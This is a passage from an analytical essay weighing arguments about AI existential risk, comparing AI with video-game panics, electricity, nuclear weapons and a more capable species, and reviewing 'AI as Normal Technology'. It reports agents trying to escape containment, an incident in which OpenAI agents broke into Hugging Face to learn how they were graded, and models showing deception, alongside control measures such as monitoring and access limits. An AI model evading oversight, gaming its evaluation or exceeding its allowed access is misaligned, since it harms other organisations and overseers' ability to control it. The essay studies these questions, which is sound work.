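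They also cited a survey that Bostrom had used in his book, which did include a question about harm. Of the most-cited AI researchers who responded, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence than Etzioni's, but the figure combines two very different outcomes, so someone who gave 15% to the first and 0% to the second would be counted in that majority.

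Etzioni's poll shows that 74 of the 80 fellows expected no superintelligence before 2041. The 20 who answered "never" ruled out any danger from it, but the other 54 only expected it to come late, as did many of the people giving the warnings. Bostrom wrote that the usual expert forecasts put too little weight on later dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research said that they too expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to, but wanted to start the research early because they thought it would take several decades.

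Dafoe and Russell gave another reason to distrust confident claims that the danger was far off. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell picked this case because Rutherford was wrong, and people tend to forget the many times eminent scientists were right to dismiss an idea. Still, the case shows that an expert's failure to see how something could be done is weak evidence that it can't be.

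### Whether anyone would see it coming

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course, and Schneier on Security (2023) agrees. Progress since then partly supports him. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that AI has improved in smaller steps with each model than some researchers feared, so developers can correct their safeguards as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work, thinks that people can fail many times and still be all right. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

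But people also have to agree on what they are seeing. Etzioni later proposed a list of "canaries", developments that would warn of human-level AI in time to prepare for it. The canaries in *New article from Oren Etzioni* include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models now solve these puzzles easily, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Arguably, then, some of the developments on the list have already happened, but no general alarm followed.

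In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Etzioni and Max Tegmark, a physicist who has warned of AI risk since 2014, then debated whether this was rogue AI or human error. It may have been both, since poor containment matters more when agents try to escape.

Gradual change can also be dangerous in itself. Krueger told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and that "we are handing over more and more power to it". Even if everyone saw this happening, it could be hard to reverse, because each step would be convenient for the person taking it.

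### Whether early work would help

Ng told his interviewer that evil AI was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. The history of the field partly supports him. In the 2010s many safety researchers were thinking of systems that learn by trial and error in simulated environments, as AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Nobody knew how to teach such a system human values. Companies then built language models from vast amounts of human writing, and the models learned a good deal about human values from it. Some of the earlier safety work had therefore focused on the wrong kind of system.

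Other early work proved useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by long-term safety, published a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT. The researchers could do this because they tested their ideas on existing systems, and the Mars comparison leaves out that option. In a 2015 online discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a participant pointed out that Ng had chosen for his comparison a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened.

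Early work can also take attention from problems that are already here. Ng worried that fear of "evil killer AI" was leading policymakers to spend resources on a "phantom" instead of preparing for people losing their jobs. That is a reasonable argument about how much to spend on early work, but it doesn't justify spending nothing.

### The price of asking

The exchange of 2016 gives a glimpse of how researchers talked about the subject, in addition to the taboo that Krueger described to Canadian politicians. Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologized to Bostrom, who accepted, but a senior scientist had thought the remark fair and Etzioni had thought it fit to print. A younger researcher who read it would have learned what colleagues might say about anyone who raised the topic. As late as 2020, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*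 (2020) valued Russell's new book on controlling AI partly as proof that top scientists now thought the subject worth writing about, which suggests that the subject was not yet fully respectable.

People who worried about AI risk could be insulting too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared doubters with people who reject other scientific findings, and suggested interventions to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. The comparison wrongly assumes that the science was settled.

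The dismissal may have been reasonable at the time. A researcher in 2015 who trusted experiments over long abstract arguments had nothing to experiment on. Etzioni objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", and the two were separate in the programs of the day. A chess program, for example, does nothing until somebody starts a game. Customers want agents that act alone, and companies have since built them, so the distinction is still correct but less reassuring. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, held a moderate version of this view. According to the same 2015 discussion, he thought human-level AI was not near, it would raise important issues once it was near, and people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it.

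The evidence available in 2015 supported LeCun's position fairly well. It gave much less support to the claim that the danger was centuries away, and it did not justify the ridicule at all.

### Changes of mind

Even in the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone. The worry became harder to dismiss that May, when Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Bengio also went public with his concerns. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that researchers had expected AI to take decades or even centuries, and that it might now be only a few years away. By their own accounts,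 much of what changed was how soon they expected such AI, the point on which Ng's comparison had seemed strongest. In September 2026 Hinton said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatures (Goudarzi, 2023). The next day Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that a global priority should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher, told VentureBeat that public debate treated extinction as the dominant view of AI, although most researchers were not very concerned about it. Larger surveys have since measured researchers' views directly. LeCun had become less moderate since 2015, calling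 fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

LeCun has not softened his position since. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with agents, which he blames on leaky and badly designed enclosures. He still believes the danger is distant in one sense, because he thinks language models cannot lead to humanlike intelligence, and his own company is developing an alternative. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a system that suddenly dominates humanity cannot appear.

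Ng also still rejects the claim, but he now uses aviation as his comparison instead of Mars. At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, covered in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that people cannot control aeroplanes perfectly but have made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He thinks AI is in the middle of the same process and that there is "important engineering work to be done", which is very different from saying that nobody can work on the problem productively. The new comparison relies heavily on the danger arriving gradually, because engineers can learn from a failure only if people survive to investigate it.

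Etzioni now focuses more on what to do about AI risks. Writing in *Etzioni on AI* in August, Etzioni (2026) called that summer's break-ins entirely predictable. He argued that better alignment, or training an AI to act as its makers intend, would not prevent the next one, and proposed limiting what an agent can access. He and Tegmark still disagree about whether rogue AI carried out the Hugging Face attack. But in October Etzioni wrote that they agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

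## Video games as a precedent for false alarm and for fast progress

Ng compared AI first with Mars and later with aeroplanes. Video games offer two more comparisons, with opposite implications. Politicians and parents once feared that violent games would make children violent. That fear now looks exaggerated, so people who remember it may expect the fear of AI to fade too. But people who remember games going from a white dot on a black screen to nearly photographic scenes in about forty years may expect AI to improve just as much.

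### From the Senate to the Supreme Court

In December 1993 two US senators, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl, held hearings on violent games. One of their main examples was *Mortal Kombat*, in which a winning player could tear out the loser's spine. The industry feared legislation, and the next year it set up a board to give games age ratings.

California went further in 2005 and banned the sale or rental of violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The industry sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Writing for the majority, Justice Antonin Scalia noted that people had earlier blamed dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books and television for corrupting the young. He thought little of the evidence, which included a study in which children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e"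 as "explode" than as "explore". The psychologist California mainly relied on had admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects as the games.

Because the law restricted speech, the Court required California to prove that games caused harm, and ruled that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". It did not find that games were harmless, and Scalia allowed that they might be a problem. The burden of proof came from the constitutional protection of speech, so it isn't a guide to how much proof people should demand before they worry about other kinds of danger.

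Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the Court's result but not its reasoning. He warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older, familiar one, because its effects on society may become apparent only with time. The same warning applies to anyone who assumes that alarm about AI is false because alarm about video games was.

### What the studies of aggression found

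Psychologists still disagree about whether violent games make young people more aggressive. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. Aggressive children may simply prefer violent games, so the analysis adjusted for each participant's initial aggression. Those who played violent games more were still somewhat more aggressive later. The standardized effect was 0.113 (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.128), where 0 means no relationship. In Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018), Hull called the association clear.

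The next year, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, found almost no link between the two. Their study was a registered report: a journal accepted the plan before they collected any data, so they could not pick the analysis with the most striking result. They surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and an equal number of carers. The adolescents named the games they had played most in the past month, a coder looked up the official violence ratings, and the carers reported on fighting, bullying and similar behaviour. The correlation between time spent on violent games and aggression was 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10). An earlier meta-analysis of 37 studies had found a correlation of 0.21.

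That estimate adjusts for how aggressive the adolescents said they were in general, which could hide part of an effect if games change people's general temper. But even without any adjustment, the correlation was only 0.08. The data also cover only one month, so they cannot rule out an effect that builds up over years.

The same data could have supported a much more alarming headline. Adolescents who agreed with the statement "I spend a lot of time playing video games" tended to be rated as more aggressive by their carers, with a correlation of 0.25. Przybylski and Weinstein remark that, without a plan fixed in advance, researchers who wanted a positive result might have seized on this one.

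In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) reviewed studies that followed about 21,000 young people over time, in 28 samples, and found an average effect of 0.059. In the studies that followed more of the recommended practices, such as using independent ratings of how violent a game is, the effect was 0.012 and indistinguishable from zero. The effect was also slightly smaller in longer studies, although it should be larger if harm accumulates. Studies that cited no contrary research reported an effect of 0.114, against 0.032 for the others, which suggests that some researchers found what they expected.

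Drummond and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link. One reviewer argued for a threshold of about 0.04, under which the same average would have counted as a meaningful effect. Another argued for about 0.2.

The two sides are therefore closer in their numbers than in their conclusions. Squaring 0.113 and 0.059 suggests that games could account for roughly 1.3% and 0.3% of the variation in aggression. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, which defends a causal effect, describes it as typically "not large". The fear behind the hearings also went well beyond bad temper. According to *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*, an American Psychological Association task force linked violent games to aggression but had too little evidence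 to link them to delinquency or crime. So the alarm was exaggerated, though games may slightly increase aggression.

### Why the alarms repeat

Every few decades people seem to have much the same argument about a new technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Americans had owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would rather their children listened to radio plays than used their phones.

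Orben, a psychologist, names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever. It has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads quickly, and people connect it with something that already worries them, such as youth crime. They tend to assume that technology drives society and that society can do little to steer it.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by defending children against an industry, which is easier than tackling poverty or bad schools. They leave the search for solutions to scientists.
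3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have no common theory that carries over from the last technology. They start again by asking whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children and which content.
4. **No progress and a new panic.** The research comes too late to guide policy. Another technology becomes popular, and the boulder rolls back down.

The first stage draws on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 theory of moral panics. In Cohen's account, people come to see a person, group or thing, usually in a stereotyped form, as a threat to society's values. Editors, religious leaders and politicians then condemn it and offer remedies, until the concern disappears or drops out of public view. The people supposedly at risk, such as children, often have little power, and those who raise the alarm rarely think they could be affected themselves.

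In Orben's account, the public stopped worrying about radio, comics, television and games because it moved on to something newer, not because evidence settled the worries. People may take this history to show that the fears were false, but a fear that fades in this way may also have been partly right and then forgotten.

Worries about what chatbots do to children fit the cycle closely. The AI risk claim fits it less well, because it is not about how young people spend their free time, and the people who make it think they could be harmed too. The cycle is also a poor argument for waiting. Orben cites David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are clear, people depend on it so much that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. Orben considers strict precaution too extreme because it neglects the benefits, but also argues that policymakers cannot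 wait for complete evidence.

### Andreessen's version

A week after the extinction statement of May 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the site of his venture capital firm, a16z. According to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023), he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He argued that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, citing electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. ITIF, a technology policy institute, included video games in a similar list in *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), its introduction to a podcast about social media.

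Andreessen admits that many new technologies have had bad results and that a panic can form around a legitimate concern, which greatly weakens his argument. Calling the fear of AI a moral panic can describe how people are behaving, but it also implies that the fear is out of proportion, and nobody can know that without first examining the evidence about AI.

He separately argues that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and will no more develop a wish to kill people than a toaster will. But a program can do damage without wishing to. He also makes the familiar complaint that nothing could refute the claim, and adds that nobody has said how people would know they were nearing danger. The last objection is better because researchers could try to answer it.

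AI developers' own warnings are awkward for Andreessen, since the makers of radios and comics did not call their products a threat to humanity. He responds by questioning motives. He says campaigns for regulation bring together "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", named after the two groups that wanted alcohol banned in the United States in the 1920s. SiliconANGLE (2023) describes his Baptists as the missionaries of the panic and his Bootleggers as those who take advantage of it. He suspects some safety researchers of being Bootleggers because they are paid to worry. In response to AI developers who raise the alarm, he quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He tells readers to watch what the developers do.

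That advice is reasonable for an executive who warns of extinction and keeps building, but it does not fit Hinton, who had already left Google. Andreessen also has a financial motive, because his firm invests in technology companies that regulation could hurt. He concedes that the Baptists can be right even when others are using them, so you can't tell whether the warning is true by sorting people into the two groups.

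### Which precedents count

Some alarms about new products were correct. In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Public health scientists warned that the exhaust would poison people, and several workers who made the compound died in 1924. The companies insisted that the fuel was safe. It stayed on sale in the United States for most of the century, and the lead damaged the brains of a great many children.

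In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases.

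| | Who raised the alarm | Harm claimed | Did the makers share the worry? | Could people correct an error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent games | Politicians, parents, some psychologists | Aggression and crime among the young | Mostly no | Yes, quickly |
| Leaded petrol | Public health scientists | Mass lead poisoning | No | They could stop selling it, but not undo the damage |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Atmospheric chemists | More ultraviolet light, more skin cancer | Not at first | Yes, over many decades |
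| AI | Some leading AI researchers, and outsiders | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Some do | Before a catastrophe perhaps, afterwards no |

Whether past warnings seem exaggerated depends on what people compare AI with. New media, such as novels, radio, comics, television and games, have a record of exaggerated fears, but scientists' warnings about industrial products were borne out in cases such as lead and ozone depletion.

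The short list of correct warnings may be selective. Lead and ozone are famous because the scientists were right, but scientists have raised false alarms too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and famine on that scale did not occur. Even the worries of a technology's own developers are an uncertain guide to its dangers. In 1974 molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. They met the next year to agree on precautions, and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen. It is hard to tell whether the precautions helped or the danger had never existed.

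The correct warnings were convincing before the harm was obvious because scientists could test them. They could measure lead in blood and show in a laboratory that chlorine destroys ozone. The AI risk claim is weaker in this respect, because researchers can test only parts of it. But it is the only case in the table where a mistake could be irreversible. Parents who ignored the alarm about *Mortal Kombat* could change their minds a year later with little harm done, so they could wait for better studies. The case for waiting was much weaker for leaded petrol, and it is weaker still for AI if the claim has any reasonable chance of being true.

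### From *Pong* to photorealism

The other comparison is based on how games have improved. At a conference in June 2016, Elon Musk said that forty years earlier there had been *Pong*, "two rectangles and a dot", and that now millions of people played at once in photorealistic 3D worlds that improved every year, as The Washington Times (2016) reported. He reasoned that if games kept improving at any rate, they would become indistinguishable from reality. Future people could then run billions of such worlds, he argued, so the chance that ours is the original would be one in billions.

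Musk was arguing that we live in a simulation, not that AI is dangerous. According to Gizmodo, he remarked separately at the same event on the chance that people will become pets to superintelligent AI. But the first half of his argument is easy to apply to AI. The argument would be that chatbots that could barely hold a conversation became agents that write software, so AI should surpass people at everything in a few more decades, or much sooner.

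The weak point is the phrase "any rate of improvement at all". Suppose a game's realism is 50 out of 100, where 100 is indistinguishable from reality. It gains 20 points in the next decade, 10 in the one after, then 5, halving each time. The game improves forever, but the gains add up to only 40 points, so it never passes 90. Predicting that something will reach a given level requires knowing how its rate of improvement changes.

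Many players would describe the progress of graphics differently from Musk. The move from flat pictures to 3D worlds in the 1990s transformed games. Although computing power has kept growing since then, a new console now brings sharper reflections and better hair, which some players notice only when they compare the old and new versions side by side.

For example, games commonly draw a wheel as a polygon with many short sides. If the polygon has *n* sides and its corners lie on a circle of radius *r*, the largest gap between the polygon and the circle is *r*(1 − cos(π/*n*)). For a radius of 100 pixels, six sides leave a gap of 13.4 pixels, and the wheel looks like a hexagon. Twelve sides leave 3.4 pixels, 24 leave 0.9 and 48 leave 0.2. The number of sides doubles each time, but the first doubling removes ten pixels of error and the last removes less than one, which hardly anyone will see.

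Realistic lighting behaves similarly. A program can estimate how a room looks by following random rays of light, which leaves the picture grainy. Halving the grain takes four times as many rays, so if chips double in speed every two years, the grain halves every four years. It might fall from 8% to 4%, then to 2% and 1%. Each improvement looks half as big as the one before, although the chips are still improving at the same rate.

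### Does AI improve like graphics?

Graphics have a natural limit, because a picture cannot usefully be more detailed than the eye can see, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Chess programs matched the best human players and then went on to beat them consistently. AI could still slow down for other reasons, such as a shortage of data or money, but the history of graphics gives no reason to expect it to stop at human level.

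Small gains can also matter more in AI than they do on a screen. Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each. At 90% per step, it completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 95% that rises to 36%, and at 99% to 82%. The second improvement is smaller per step, four points instead of five, but it raises the success rate for the whole task by 46 points instead of 24. Someone who tests only single steps may think AI is levelling off just as it becomes reliable enough to work alone.

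Scores on a fixed exam cannot show whether AI is reaching diminishing returns, as graphics did, because they must flatten as they approach 100%, even if ability keeps growing. A better test would use tasks with no built-in maximum, such as ever longer pieces of work, and check whether each doubling of computing power adds less than the last. Researchers could also show people answers from old and new models without saying which is which. If people stopped preferring the new ones, they might be like the player who cannot see the better hair, or their questions might just have become too easy. The comparison would point to diminishing returns only if experts with hard problems also saw no difference.

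Video games and AI also share hardware. A footnote in *A Divisive Question*, an essay in the games-industry newsletter Push to Talk, notes that Nvidia, which makes many of the chips behind today's AI, was effectively a games company. Its founder, Jensen Huang, called video games "our killer app" because their sales paid for research into hard computing problems. The same family of chips that now brings small improvements to a game's shadows has made large improvements in AI possible, so the shrinking gains in graphics are weak evidence about what more computing power can do elsewhere.

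*A Divisive Question* argues that whether people think AI is improving exponentially predicts a lot about their other views of it. People in the games industry who don't think so can treat AI as an annoyance that may bring slightly cleverer characters and more quarrels between artists and managers, then fade much as blockchain games did. To those who do, today's quarrels seem minor compared with what is coming. The writer leans towards optimism and has written for a newsletter run by Andreessen's firm, but admits that falling prices do not show that AI will get exponentially smarter. Solar panels, for example, become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production but still do the same thing.

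The prediction has limits even within the games industry. Artists who accuse AI companies of stealing their work can hold that view whatever they expect of future models. One commenter expected improvement to be closer to logarithmic, with each gain harder than the last, and pointed out that Google's self-driving car was 80% finished in 2018 and only 90% finished seven years later. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, though, so the slow last part of that project made it useful. The same commenter thought existing models could already support a new kind of strategy game, in which players command armies by dictating orders in English.

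The essay relies on its writer's conversations rather than a survey, and none of the studies of games and aggression asked anyone about AI. This evidence doesn't show whether either comparison changes what people believe about AI or only helps them express what they already thought. To help find out, researchers could show some people *Pong* next to a modern game and others two modern games made five years apart, then ask everyone how much they expect AI to improve.

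## Electricity, nuclear weapons or a second species: what AI is compared with

The comparisons with video games leave open what kind of thing AI is. The introduction to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, presents AI as either "a new species", to which comparisons with past technologies don't apply, or "something more normal than that". Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had argued for the "normal" view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

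*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to describe technologies as important as electricity and the internet. It argues that AI is a tool people can control and that it will change society gradually. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, and said he was glad that people were researching them. Readers who know only the paper's title may assume that it treats AI risk as unserious.

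### What electricity suggests about speed

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that news reports often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is when people and organizations start using them. Methods can advance suddenly, but the economy changes only as fast as the two slower processes allow, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect those to take decades.

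Their main precedent is electricity, as the economist Paul David described it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Electrifying a factory saved little by itself. The gains came once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers.

Innovation can also be slow. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers had to expand testing cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam scores as a guide to AI's effects for a related reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly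 tests knowledge of the law, not the rest of a lawyer's work.

The obvious objection is that people took up AI unusually fast. About 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% adopted personal computers within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were far more expensive and that these figures don't measure how much people use the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. They also admitted they had been wrong to attribute the feeling that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies to a cognitive bias. They now thought the feeling had a real cause, which is that new abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide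 whether to use them.

The comparison works because people must reorganize their work before they gain much from either electricity or AI. It could fail where someone can use AI without reorganizing, as attackers often can. Narayanan and Kapoor say so themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 criminal groups each have a 1% chance of adopting a new AI tool in its first year. Economists would hardly notice if 1% of ordinary firms adopted it. But if the criminal groups decide independently, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. Slow average adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly cause mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will suddenly become dangerous.

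The journalist Derek Thompson divided the argument in roughly this way in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but was far more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their guide had already said that someone could coherently accept only one half of their case, because the two halves have little in common.

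### Control without a breakthrough

Narayanan and Kapoor begin the half about safety by rejecting the term "superintelligence", which they think is incoherent as people usually define it. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they think people can use existing engineering methods to prevent a very capable system from gaining dangerous power. Companies can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards. They can give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, mainly because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable.

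This depends on people with AI tools keeping up with AI that works alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people already cannot do so in chess, where a human playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few important tasks are like chess. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

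Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rival scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant humans aided by tools. They argued that elections involve a good deal of chance, and that a trained team with fairly simple software can predict nearly everything about them that is predictable. This answer is reasonable for elections but less reassuring for tasks in which speed and numbers matter more than chance, such as searching thousands of programs for a security flaw.

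### A "speculative" catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these. They use "speculative" in an unusual sense, to describe a risk whose true size may be zero, where further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled which. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance in the next decade is different, because further research can't settle it.

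Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the risk from misalignment may be zero because organizations test systems before trusting them. In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor instead imagine a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it serious power.

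An AI could also behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure, would still be in place if those checks missed it. The robot example doesn't address deception, because the robot fails its tests openly.

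Calling a risk "speculative" can make it sound safe to ignore. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, objects to putting risks in a speculative category and then giving that category low priority. The asteroid comparison doesn't support doing so, because astronomers responded to a speculative risk by measuring it urgently. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI's risks, but they oppose restricting who can build or obtain powerful models while the danger remains so uncertain.

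Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. Governments could help hospitals and power grids secure their computers, for example, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures help whether the attacker is a person or an AI. They admit, however, that a policy against one danger can worsen another. Keeping powerful models in few hands might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Releasing models openly would avoid that, but could let a superintelligence loose if one were possible. Society could not recover from extinction, so someone who thinks it has even a few per cent chance may accept most of their account of history but reject their policy.

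### What the authors changed after 2025

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. They also summarized the thesis by saying that benefits and risks arise when AI "is deployed, not when it is developed". An incident in July 2026 counts against that claim. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before they had been deployed to anyone. The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

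Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. These are serious concessions because their optimism about control relied on companies having good commercial reasons to exercise it.

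They argue that companies should focus more on control than on alignment. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will need new research. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

They also say that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", since the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from able to do serious harm. That is encouraging, but the evidence is selective because investigators are most likely to catch the agents that hide badly. We can therefore infer little about any agents they missed. Still, people would probably notice a large disaster even if they could not tell what had caused it.

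### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The 2023 extinction statement listed AI alongside nuclear war as a global risk. Both AI and nuclear weapons could kill on an enormous scale, and rivals hurry to develop them because each fears the other will get there first. People who accept the comparison often conclude that governments should limit the spread of AI as they limited the spread of the bomb.

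Narayanan and Kapoor identify a difference that could invalidate this inference. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a scarce physical material that governments could control. Even then, governments needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best systems within months. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that export limits can keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long, because companies release models that anyone can download. Making Science Public (2024), a blog that follows metaphors in science, quotes a blunter objection that rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons would fail to stop powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition.

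These objections weaken the case for a treaty, but not the case that AI is dangerous. A weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb and much easier to copy would be worse than a nuclear bomb. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading about the danger, since a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, while warnings about AI include the possibility that systems will act against everyone's wishes.

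Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe reactors, because a reactor accident would mainly harm the country that allowed it. In many countries, public opposition to reactors grew strong enough to hold the industry back. This argument depends on harm staying close to whoever causes it. But fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and software crosses them far more easily. OpenAI's agents did their damage at another company, so the harm was not confined to the firm that took too few precautions.

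### A more capable species

The survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Stuart Russell and others fear that people could end up in the gorillas' position if AI becomes much more capable than humans. They infer that power follows general ability. The more capable side need not be hostile to endanger the other, as in Harris's comparison with ants.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They point out that people today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. On this view, AI is simply more of the technology that put humans in charge.

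This is a good account of where human power came from, but it doesn't settle who will hold power in future. AI agents can also use tools, and they learn from the same written knowledge. The argument is reassuring only if AI remains something that people use, and the people who make the gorilla comparison doubt that it will.

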